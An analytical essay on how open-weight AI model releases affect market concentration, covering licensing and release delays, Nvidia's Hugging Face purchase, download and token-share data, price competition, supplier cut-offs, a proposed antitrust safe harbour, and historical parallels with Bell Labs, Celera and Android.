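A firm can make its AI model fully open and still shut out a rival. Xu and colleagues also consider a merger in which the incumbent and the deployer use only the incumbent's model. The merged firm chooses full openness because it has no independent customer to lose. If the deployer learns a lot from using the model, the merger can benefit users as well as the firm, but the entrant still loses its chance to serve them.

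### Licences, delays and hosting

Companies that release a model's weights can use the licence to limit what others do with them. According to RedMonk, Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for its predecessor, K2. Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion parameters under the permissive Apache License, but it restricts commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion. Outsiders can study the larger model, but Alibaba has more control over who makes money from it.

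It is unclear how well such licence terms would hold up in court, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. Chinese military users allegedly ignored the terms of Meta's licence, but a cloud company with many customers is easier to find and sue than a foreign military. Licences may therefore restrain states less than they restrain commercial rivals, who matter most for market power.

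Size also limits who can use a free model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, just holding the model in memory requires 2.8 terabytes, or 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would have to pay a company, possibly the developer, to run it for them. Alibaba, for example, charges for running Qwen models on its cloud. By August 2026, other people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Xu and colleagues. Alibaba could charge for running these versions too, though other companies can compete to host them if the licence allows it.

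A developer can also sell a model before releasing its weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. RedMonk believes the reasons for delay have shifted from safety reviews toward commercial considerations. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four months on Epoch AI's general index. A 100-day wait is nearly that long, so the developer may have a better closed model to sell by the time it gives the old one away.

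Firms sometimes don't release a model's weights at all. Meta did not release those of Behemoth, a Llama model. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people can use only through Meta's own applications and programming interface. That August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times. In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues suggested that Meta might be the rogue giant that kept open-source AI alive, but they doubted that its commitment would last.

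RedMonk suggests that some developers may have closed their models partly because it is unclear how to make money from open weights. Xu and colleagues describe strategies that could also explain Meta's decisions, but they warn that differences in capability or marketing can produce similar patterns. Whatever the reason, Meta decided separately for each model whether to give it to outsiders.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

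A company can also gain influence over open models it did not make, for example by buying the platform that hosts them. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models that month, according to Nvidia figures cited in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year.

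Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, and these are a complementary asset because wider use of open models is likely to increase demand for chips. In August 2026, it announced a $6 billion deal with the coding start-up Poolside to support open AI development in the United States, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to different models, clouds and chipmakers.

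The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia could, for instance, make models that run best on its own chips easier to find on the site. There is no evidence that it plans to do this, and users could copy a model's weights to another site if the licence permits. But moving Hugging Face's millions of users and the tools they have built around it would be harder. The department has also explored whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they bought its other products, according to The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*. These inquiries do not show that Nvidia did anything wrong.

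Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was still under review in late November 2026, and Nvidia said it expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month and then returned. Mint reported that, while he was gone, developers worried his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, promised to keep supporting open-source AI whoever ran Nvidia, but Nvidia could replace him after the sale.

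### Openness as a promise

Because nobody can recall published weights, Xu and colleagues treat the incumbent's first release as a credible promise to remain at least that open in the second period. In practice, the promise covers only the models already released. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it after Meta introduced Muse Spark, but having Llama gave them no right to the newer model.

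Bostrom thinks openness now could make developers more likely to share advanced AI later, if it became a norm among them or they made commitments they could not easily abandon. Rivals who expected a share of the benefits would then take fewer risks, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and would find it easier to cooperate. But a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it. The developer could stop publishing just when its models become most valuable, so its rivals still have a reason to race.

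Bostrom suggests that developers could own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures. Either arrangement could give rivals a stake in each other's success without relying on a promise to publish. A laboratory that owned part of a rival would profit if the rival won, even if the rival kept its methods and weights secret.

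## What open models have done to concentration in the AI market

If openness reduces market power, the spread of good open-weight models should have divided usage and revenue among more firms. So far it has divided usage much more than revenue.

### How to measure concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70 per cent and three others have 10 per cent each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the first example and about 1.9 in the second.

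HHI squares each firm's market share, so it depends mostly on the largest firms. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants, from 0 (all equal) to 1. If a thousand hobbyists joined the four equal firms and took 1 per cent of the market between them, HHI would fall only from 2,500 to about 2,450, but the Gini coefficient would rise from 0 to nearly 1.

Neither number measures market power directly. A firm with a large share can't charge much more than its rivals if customers can easily leave, while one with a small share may be able to charge high prices if nobody else sells what its customers need. Both numbers also depend on whether one counts downloads, usage or money, which can give very different answers in AI.

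### Who makes the open models that people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured concentration among open models using Hugging Face's internal download records, which are more precise than the public ones. The records cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face.

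The download counts include at most one download per user per day and exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads. Many of the results also count only downloads of models less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, then appeared, and thousands of people published their own adaptations. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20 per cent to over 50 per cent, and by 2025 the three American firms had only a marginal share. The share held by companies of all kinds fell from 69 per cent in the period up to 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while independent users' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

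Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten most downloaded developers had shares ranging from 16.4 down to 2.2 per cent. These figures imply an HHI between about 460 and 570, about what 20 developers of equal size would produce. But concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together took 14 per cent of recent downloads, and China's share reached 17.1 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for the United States. These country shares leave out more than half of the total, which came from unaffiliated users and international online groups that the study did not assign to any country.

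Three of the top ten developers mainly repackage other people's models, for example by compressing them to run on a laptop. Longpre and colleagues found that these three had over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Counting them as separate developers makes the market look less concentrated than it is, because someone who downloads a repackaged DeepSeek model still depends on DeepSeek for the next version.

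The models people download have also become less open. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79 per cent of downloads in 2022, but only about 39 per cent in 2025.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of usage. One download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers, and someone who uses an open model through a website doesn't download it at all. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot, and in a sample of popular models, only about a fifth of downloads were of models that generate text. Much of the American firms' earlier share of downloads came from tools that classify or compare text and images. Most importantly, the data exclude closed models, so OpenAI's share of downloads could fall to zero even as it took over the market for paid AI.

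### Open models' share of usage and spending

Newer figures count tokens, which reflect usage better than downloads do. Developers can use AI Gateway, a service from the software company Vercel, to send requests to models from many laboratories. The table shows how much of AI Gateway's traffic and spending went to open-weight models in 2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports the April and June figures, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports the July figures. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

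| Month | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average price of a closed model's token, relative to an open model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | At least 3 times |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | At least 9 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 times |
| September | 71% | 23% | 8 times |

The gateway looks far more concentrated by spending than by usage. In July, Anthropic processed 30 per cent of tokens, DeepSeek about 25, OpenAI 13 and Google 11. That gives an HHI of roughly 1,800 to 2,000, about the same as a market with five equal suppliers. But Anthropic received 65 per cent of spending, which alone puts the HHI for spending above 4,200, the level of a market with fewer than 2.4 equal suppliers.

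Usage has shifted similarly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62 per cent of its tokens in January 2026 and 23 per cent in July. Weekly use of these models still almost tripled, to 13 trillion tokens, but they accounted for only about 17 per cent of the growth in OpenRouter's weekly total, which rose from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion.

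Revenue from closed models can also rise while their share of spending falls. Total spending on Vercel's gateway grew 37 per cent in July, so spending on closed models rose by at least a quarter even though their share fell.

Neither service represents the whole market, so their data show the direction of change more clearly than the exact shares. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its selection of models and its user base are limited, and because it attracts extra traffic for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Vercel values usage at list prices, which may differ from what customers pay, and its July figures count only four Chinese laboratories as open-weight suppliers. Usage that bypasses the gateway, such as by a bank with its own OpenAI contract or a company running Qwen on its own chips, doesn't appear.

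### Why closed firms keep most of the money

Suppose open models process a share v of all tokens, and closed models charge r times as much per token. Then

open models' share of spending = v / (v + r(1 − v))

With v = 0.56 and r = 8, this gives 14 per cent, as in August. At that price ratio, open models would need to process 89 per cent of tokens to receive half the money.

Whether a closed model is worth its higher price depends on the cost of failure. In a hypothetical case, a task costs $1 with an open model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and $8 with a closed one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If a failure costs the customer $20, the expected total is $3 with the open model and $9 with the closed one. If a failure costs $1,000, the expected totals are $101 and $58. The closed model is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than $140.

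Many companies have a lot of work that cheaper models can do. Tinder's annual rate of AI spending rose from $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million in July, and its chief technology officer said that the best closed models were already intelligent enough for 90 per cent of its tasks. AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, uses open models for about 40 per cent of its AI work and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year. Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight* reports both examples, citing the Financial Times. Taboga cites average OpenRouter prices in 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, AT&T's volume would cost about $31 million a year with closed models and $4 million with open ones.

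In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, but Anthropic received more than 80 per cent of the money. Mistakes in software development can be expensive. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how good a model they need and then compare prices among models of that standard, so DeepSeek was hardly competing with Anthropic's Opus models.

Long tasks may strengthen the position of the best closed models. Taboga considers a model that has learned by imitating another one and has a small chance ε of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

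1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model trained by imitation has an independent 1 per cent chance of departing from the behaviour it copies at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 per cent in a ten-step task and 87 per cent in a 200-step one. Training by trial and error teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, but a model trained by imitation may be unable to recover after its first departure. This would matter most for open models that rely heavily on distillation.

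Customers also pay for things that a model's weights don't provide. They may want software that lets the model use other programs, servers that respond quickly, and a supplier they can hold responsible if it mishandles their data. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity to run the model.

A small number of heavy users strongly affects all these totals. In June, about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway used an open-weight model, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), although open models processed 29 per cent of all tokens. None of the ten models used by the most teams between mid-August and mid-November came from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, according to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*. Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe AI that gives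 structured answers for other software, ranked first, so a supplier other than the largest laboratories can still win many customers in a niche.

Revenue also depends on a small share of customers. Fortune (2026), citing data on American businesses from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reports that the top 1 per cent of spenders account for about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. These customers cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. If a few of them moved their work to open models, revenue shares could change quickly.

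### Whether open models force prices down

Ramp found that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. An average price can fall because suppliers charge less or because customers buy cheaper models. Only a supplier's price cut shows that competition has limited what it can charge, so the lower average alone doesn't show that competition from open models has reduced market power.

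The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6 per cent in July, entirely because customers changed models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times the average price of all other laboratories' tokens in June and 4.4 times in July.

Anthropic kept a high price during a month when open models gained share. This could reflect market power, a better product or higher running costs. Vercel points out that switching models on its gateway takes one line of code, so technical difficulty can't explain much of Anthropic's premium there. Customers elsewhere may find it harder to switch.

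Competition between closed models also affects what customers pay. Anthropic's Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as its Fable 5. TechCentral.ie reports that Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2 per cent in July to 4.9 per cent in August, while Opus 5's rose to 22.5 per cent. Anthropic kept much of this business by offering a cheaper model.

Open models appear to have begun competing for more valuable work. Their share of spending on the gateway rose from under 4 per cent to 23 per cent in three months, though closed firms still get most of the money. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, accounted for all of the increase in open models' share in July. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, saving several million dollars.

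### Economies of scale

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that economies of scale favour concentration in AI. A developer has to pay for training whether it has one customer or a million. If training costs $1 billion, a firm that processes 1,000 trillion tokens has to recover $1 per million tokens on top of its running costs, while a firm that processes 100 trillion has to recover $10. The larger firm can charge less and still make a profit, which brings it more customers.

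A company that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it, so even a small host can compete on price. Taboga notes that the price then depends on the cost of renting chips rather than on what one seller decides to charge. But if hosts undercut the developer that trained the model, the developer has to find another way to pay for the next one.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) claims that large training runs do not give a firm a lasting advantage. He argues that open models are now good enough for most work, and expects companies that build applications to displace those that train models. He cites DeepSeek's training cost of under $6 million, but that figure covers only the final run. His view that models are becoming a commodity is also weakened by Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway, which has been at least 61 per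 cent every month since December 2025 even though Anthropic charges much more than its rivals.

Grogan's account of how cloud companies finance AI is more useful for understanding concentration. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which buys Amazon's chips and cloud services. By February 2026, Amazon's stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion, though this figure relied partly on Amazon's assumptions. Amazon can profit from Anthropic as both an investor and a supplier. If customers moved from Claude to open models, Amazon's stake would probably lose value, but Amazon could still rent out chips to run those models.

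### How financial markets reacted to open and closed releases

Investors have a reason to work out who gains from a new model, so some researchers have studied financial prices for evidence. Taboga, of Italy's central bank, compared share prices around two Chinese open-weight releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. He chose short windows based on market commentary about when prices reacted, from 24 to 27 January for R1 and from 15 to 17 July for Kimi K3.

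| | Change around R1 | Change around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The overall market fell equally in both cases, but different firms lost the most. R1 was very cheap to use, and DeepSeek's claims about training costs suggested that developers might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 offered no comparable saving. A standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on it, compared with $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 on GLM-5.2. Taboga suggests that investors treated R1 as news about demand for computing power, and Kimi K3 as news that another good supplier had arrived.

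If he is right, Kimi K3 hurt other challengers more than it hurt established firms. Zhipu and MiniMax mainly sell models, while Alibaba also has cloud services and a large customer base. An open release by one challenger could therefore increase concentration by weakening the others.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Both windows fell during earnings season, and the second also coincided with fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. Taboga did not try to separate the effects of the releases from those of other news. The early fear about chips has so far proved wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

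In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Daniel Björkegren studied how government bond yields (the interest rates investors receive) changed around 23 open and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and 2025. He extended earlier work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US bond yields fell around model releases, most of them closed. Björkegren measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Some of these periods overlapped, so he used a regression to estimate the separate contributions of open and closed releases.

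Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference was statistically strong and also appeared in corporate bonds. It did not depend on how good a model was or, among open models, on whether the model was Chinese. The rise was less certain than the fall, and in some tests Björkegren could not distinguish the rise from the general trend.

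The difference has several possible explanations, and the data don't show which is correct. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect much faster growth or a catastrophe, since both give them less reason to save. By that reasoning, open releases made investors think extreme outcomes were more likely, and closed releases made them think such outcomes were less likely. Björkegren also suggests that open models may lead a wider range of firms to borrow and invest, or that investors have different beliefs about who will receive the gains. Only these last two explanations have much to do with market power. Open and closed releases might also have coincided by chance with different economic news.

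### When a supplier cuts customers off

In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to cut off Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, after SpaceX, the owner of a rival laboratory, bought the company. It proposed 12 November as the shut-off date, which gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare.

The decision affects competition in both coding tools and AI models. Cursor and OpenAI both sell coding tools, so a supplier can weaken a competitor by withholding models it depends on. But a supplier has reasons to be wary of a customer owned by a rival laboratory. Taboga notes that the acquisition gave xAI (now SpaceXAI) data on how developers use Cursor, and such data can help train models.

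If an AI supplier cuts off a company's access to its closed model, the company can switch to an open-weight model that does the work well enough. But a coding company whose users demand the best closed models would need another closed supplier, and it would have little choice in a market with only two or three.

US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until 1 July 2026. Vercel found that daily usage then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had not used it before. Many earlier users had apparently found alternatives or moved on to other work. A gateway like Vercel's makes switching between models unusually easy, so companies with direct contracts might have been slower to leave.

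A threat to cut off access can matter even if the supplier never carries it out. A customer that expects to need the next closed model may avoid competing with its supplier or accept worse terms. Open-weight models weaken this threat only while the customer can tolerate how far they lag behind closed ones. In a long dispute, a model that is good today may become inadequate as competitors get better ones.

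### The proposed antitrust safe harbour

Closed laboratories could also gain power over customers by coordinating. Competition law usually prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell or when they release it. Leading laboratories have asked for an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that would protect specified kinds of cooperation from legal action.

If every laboratory fears that its rivals will keep going, such cooperation could let them all spend more time on safety. But an agreement to delay a model could also protect the profits from existing models, and outsiders might not be able to tell which motive was stronger. The four largest frontier laboratories on Vercel's gateway received 89 per cent of spending in July. If they acted as a single firm, the HHI for spending would be at least 7,900.

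One proposal is to grant the safe harbour only in return for open releases. Customers would then have an alternative if the laboratories used their agreement to keep prices high, and other developers could build on the released models. The benefit would depend on what the laboratories had to release and when. Google and OpenAI already publish weaker models, so a condition that such releases could satisfy would require almost nothing new of them. Requiring them to release models close to the frontier would limit their market power more. But if they had agreed to hold back a model because it was dangerous, publishing its weights would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

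## Inventions that firms shared or withheld: the transistor, the human genome and Android

There is a precedent for letting dominant firms keep their position in return for sharing technology. In 1956 the US government stopped trying to break up AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, and AT&T agreed to license its patents for free. Economists have since measured what other inventors did with those patents. There is also good evidence about the human genome, part of which a private company controlled for up to two years, and about Google's Android, whose code anyone can copy.

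### Bell Labs and the transistor

In 1956 AT&T controlled 98 per cent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which had over 90 per cent of the equipment market. AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, employed about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers. Together these companies made up the Bell System.

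Bell Labs announced the transistor, the basic component of modern computers, in 1948. In January 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging a lot for the invention. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on transistors, including a factory visit. Afterwards 30 companies took licences on standard terms, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

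The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, made 7,820 patents free to almost any applicant and confined the Bell System to telecommunications. But AT&T kept Western Electric, partly because the Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against a break-up.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues counted how often later patents cited Bell's. Inventors had to cite the patents they built on, even those that were free to use. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies, matched by year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit.

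The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. By 1955 companies could already expect the settlement, and from that year to 1960 companies other than Bell cited its patents 17 per cent more often than they otherwise would have. Four large companies that already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell did not cite its patents more often, which suggests that the settlement caused the increase.

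About 70 per cent of the increase in citations to Bell's patents came from young and small firms and individual inventors, although they had made only a third of all such citations. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. Small firms may have gained more because Bell had previously preferred to swap licences, and small firms had few patents to offer in exchange.

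Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. A newcomer could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but the Bell System's telephone companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. AT&T still controlled the complementary asset, the network. The government sued again in 1974, and that case did end in AT&T's break-up.

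In 1954 AT&T itself proposed compulsory licensing as a concession, which suggests that it did not expect free licences to threaten its main business. Its shares gained about 11 per cent relative to those of other large companies early that year, when its managers were discussing a settlement with the Attorney General. Investors may have thought that sharing patents would hurt AT&T much less than losing Western Electric.

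For the transistor, the 1952 licences seem to have mattered more than the decree. Citations to transistor-related patents rose by about 52 per cent from 1953, and did not rise much further in 1956, when the remaining 2 per cent royalty disappeared. Access on standard terms may therefore have mattered more to inventors than free access. The 52 per cent estimate is uncertain because comparable patents are hard to find for such an exceptional invention.

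Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said the lawsuit allowed the American semiconductor industry to get started. He also pointed to researchers such as William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, who left Bell to start or build up other companies. But in the patent data, the increase after the decree came from people who had never worked at Bell or with its inventors.

The size of the effect depends on the method. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, apparently an earlier version of the study, put the increase in citations at 7 per cent. Even 17 per cent amounts to only about one extra citation for every eight Bell patents over six years. The finding about telephones is more consistent, as the journal version by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

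A patent publicly describes an invention but bars others from using it without permission, so the Bell decree mainly gave inventors that permission. An AI developer that keeps its methods secret also withholds the knowledge, so publishing those methods could help outsiders more than the decree did, unless the methods have already leaked.

The decree also kept Bell out of its licensees' markets, whereas an AI developer can usually compete with the companies that build on its models. Regulators set Bell's profits as a return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research after losing its patents. An AI developer that had to publish its best work might spend less on the next model.

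### Celera and the human genome

Sequencing a gene means reading the order of the chemical units in its DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began this work in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post their results online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, started its own effort in 1999 and published a draft of the genome in 2001. That draft included some genes the public project had not yet sequenced, and Celera controlled the data on them until the public project sequenced them too, which it had done by 2003.

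Celera let anyone look at its data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But users could not redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence to develop products from it. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same data would soon be free. Venter said they paid because "they didn't want to wait for it".

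Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001:

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
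| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences overstate the effect of Celera's restrictions. The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams accounted for how many papers had discussed each gene before 2001, the difference in later papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the difference in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

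She also followed the same genes over time and found that scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on a gene while Celera controlled it. That is a large effect, since the average was only 0.24 papers per gene a year.

A further test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which year a gene became public, so the two groups should have been similar. New papers soon appeared at about the same rate for both, but the 2003 genes remained about a year behind in known links to traits and diseases. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

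In principle, Celera could have licensed its data to everyone with a profitable idea, but Williams suggests several reasons why it didn't. A company that wanted a licence might have to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and could copy it. Celera also could not easily tell how much a product would cost to develop, which made it harder to agree on a price. Even some academics were unsure what they could do with the data, including one scientist who did not know whether she could share it with her graduate students.

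Celera gained fees and its customers gained early access, but later research on its genes suffered. The study doesn't divide the losses between small and large firms, so it is less informative than the Bell study about who benefits from openness. It also doesn't show that Celera's restrictions were bad overall. The public project moved its planned finish from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered. If Celera entered because it hoped to sell data, that hope may have made the whole genome available sooner. Some researchers may also have switched to other genes instead of doing less work.

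Other kinds of restrictions may do less harm. A 2015 study by Sampat and Williams, which Watzinger and colleagues cite, found that gene patents had no effect on later research.

Celera's monopoly over its genes was bound to end because the set of genes was fixed and a public project was sequencing them. An AI developer, however, can keep charging for early access by replacing its model with a better one before others catch up. Also, no public AI project is sure to match the best closed models, though the research commons that Konwinski proposes would come closer to doing so.

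AI companies that sell access to closed models may hinder product development less than Celera did, because most customers can sign up on standard terms without explaining their ideas. But these companies can see much of what customers do with the models, and they can refuse to supply a competitor, as OpenAI proposed to do with Cursor.

### Google and Android

In 2005, Google bought the company that created Android, an operating system for phones. Google publishes the source code of each new version, and anyone can modify the code to make a separate operating system, known as a fork. About 80 per cent of smart mobile devices ran Android in July 2018, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

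The free code covers an operating system's basic features but not Google's own apps, such as its Play Store, from which users download other apps. Phone makers regarded the Play Store as essential, and Google used three kinds of contract to set the terms on which they could have it or share in its advertising revenue:

- To get the Play Store, a phone maker had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser.
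- A phone maker that wanted Google's apps could not sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved, even a device without those apps.
- Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that agreed not to install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

The ban on unapproved versions made forks very risky for phone makers. A company that sold 50 million phones a year and wanted to try a fork on one million of them would have had to give up the Play Store on the other 49 million. Amazon used the open code to build a fork called Fire OS, but six of the largest phone makers refused to develop devices for it and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their contracts with Google.

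Google also withheld more of Android's software over time. Many apps rely on proprietary programming interfaces to use Google's services, so a developer who built a fork from all the code Google published could still find that popular apps did not work properly on it.

In July 2018 the European Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position, fined it €4.34 billion and ordered it to end the practices within 90 days. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the part of the decision about revenue sharing because of errors in the Commission's analysis, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). It agreed that the contracts on unapproved versions of Android could deprive those versions of a market and so strengthen Google's dominance.

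Google said after the 2022 ruling that Android had created more choice, according to BusinessLive's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022). It also argued that it needed the search app and browser on phones to pay for giving Android away, but the General Court found that Google had not proved this. The Commission did accept that Android had increased opportunities for Google's competitors, and it objected to the contracts rather than the free code.

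Android gave phone makers a free operating system and Google a route to billions of searches. Amazon could use the code but did not have access to enough phones. Google's internal documents support this account, since they show that it intended its contracts to keep incompatible forks off the market. However, there is no comparison group, and the courts did not require an estimate of what would have happened without the contracts. Amazon's Fire OS might have failed anyway, partly because it lacked the Play Store.

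Customers can combine AI models more easily than phone makers could combine versions of Android. AT&T, for example, uses open models for only part of its AI work. An open-weight model also runs without its developer's other products, if the user can get enough compute.

Similar contracts could still appear in AI if a company controlled something its customers could not do without, a possibility the US Justice Department has explored in its inquiries into Nvidia. Courts might respond too slowly to prevent lasting harm. The Commission's decision on Android came five years after the first complaint, and the final ruling came eight years after that, a far longer period than the lag between closed and open AI models.

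### When sharing helps newcomers

In the Bell and Android cases, sharing helped newcomers most where they could reach customers without the sharing company's permission. Electronics firms could sell products based on Bell's patents to anyone. But telephone makers needed a connection to Bell's network, and developers of Android forks needed phone makers who depended on Google. The genome case is evidence that even a short, fairly mild restriction on access can slow other people's work.

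A start-up that builds on an open-weight model is in some ways like the electronics firms, because it can usually rent compute from several suppliers and sell directly to customers. Its position is weaker if the model's developer also controls the customers' phones, search engine or office software. But the electronics firms could learn how to make the best transistors available, while a company that downloads a model's weights usually gets neither the best model nor full details of how the model it downloaded was trained.

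These three cases were chosen because they left good records, so they cannot show how often sharing works this way. Other studies, cited by Watzinger and colleagues and by Williams, found a wider range of effects. Later research on patented inventions rose by about 50 per cent after courts invalidated the patents. Citations to papers on certain genetically engineered mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent after the chemical company DuPont's restrictions ended. The estimates therefore range from no effect, for gene patents, to an increase of about 50 per cent.

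The Bell and genome studies also measure research and products rather than market shares or profits. More inventors can build on a technology without reducing the power of the company that dominates it, as happened in telephones.

In each case a government was strong enough to set or enforce the terms. The US government sued AT&T and helped to pay for the public genome project, and the European Commission fined Google. It might not be possible to impose terms on a developer that had a decisive strategic advantage, or on a government that held the technology itself.

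## Secret AI development and small groups inside companies and governments

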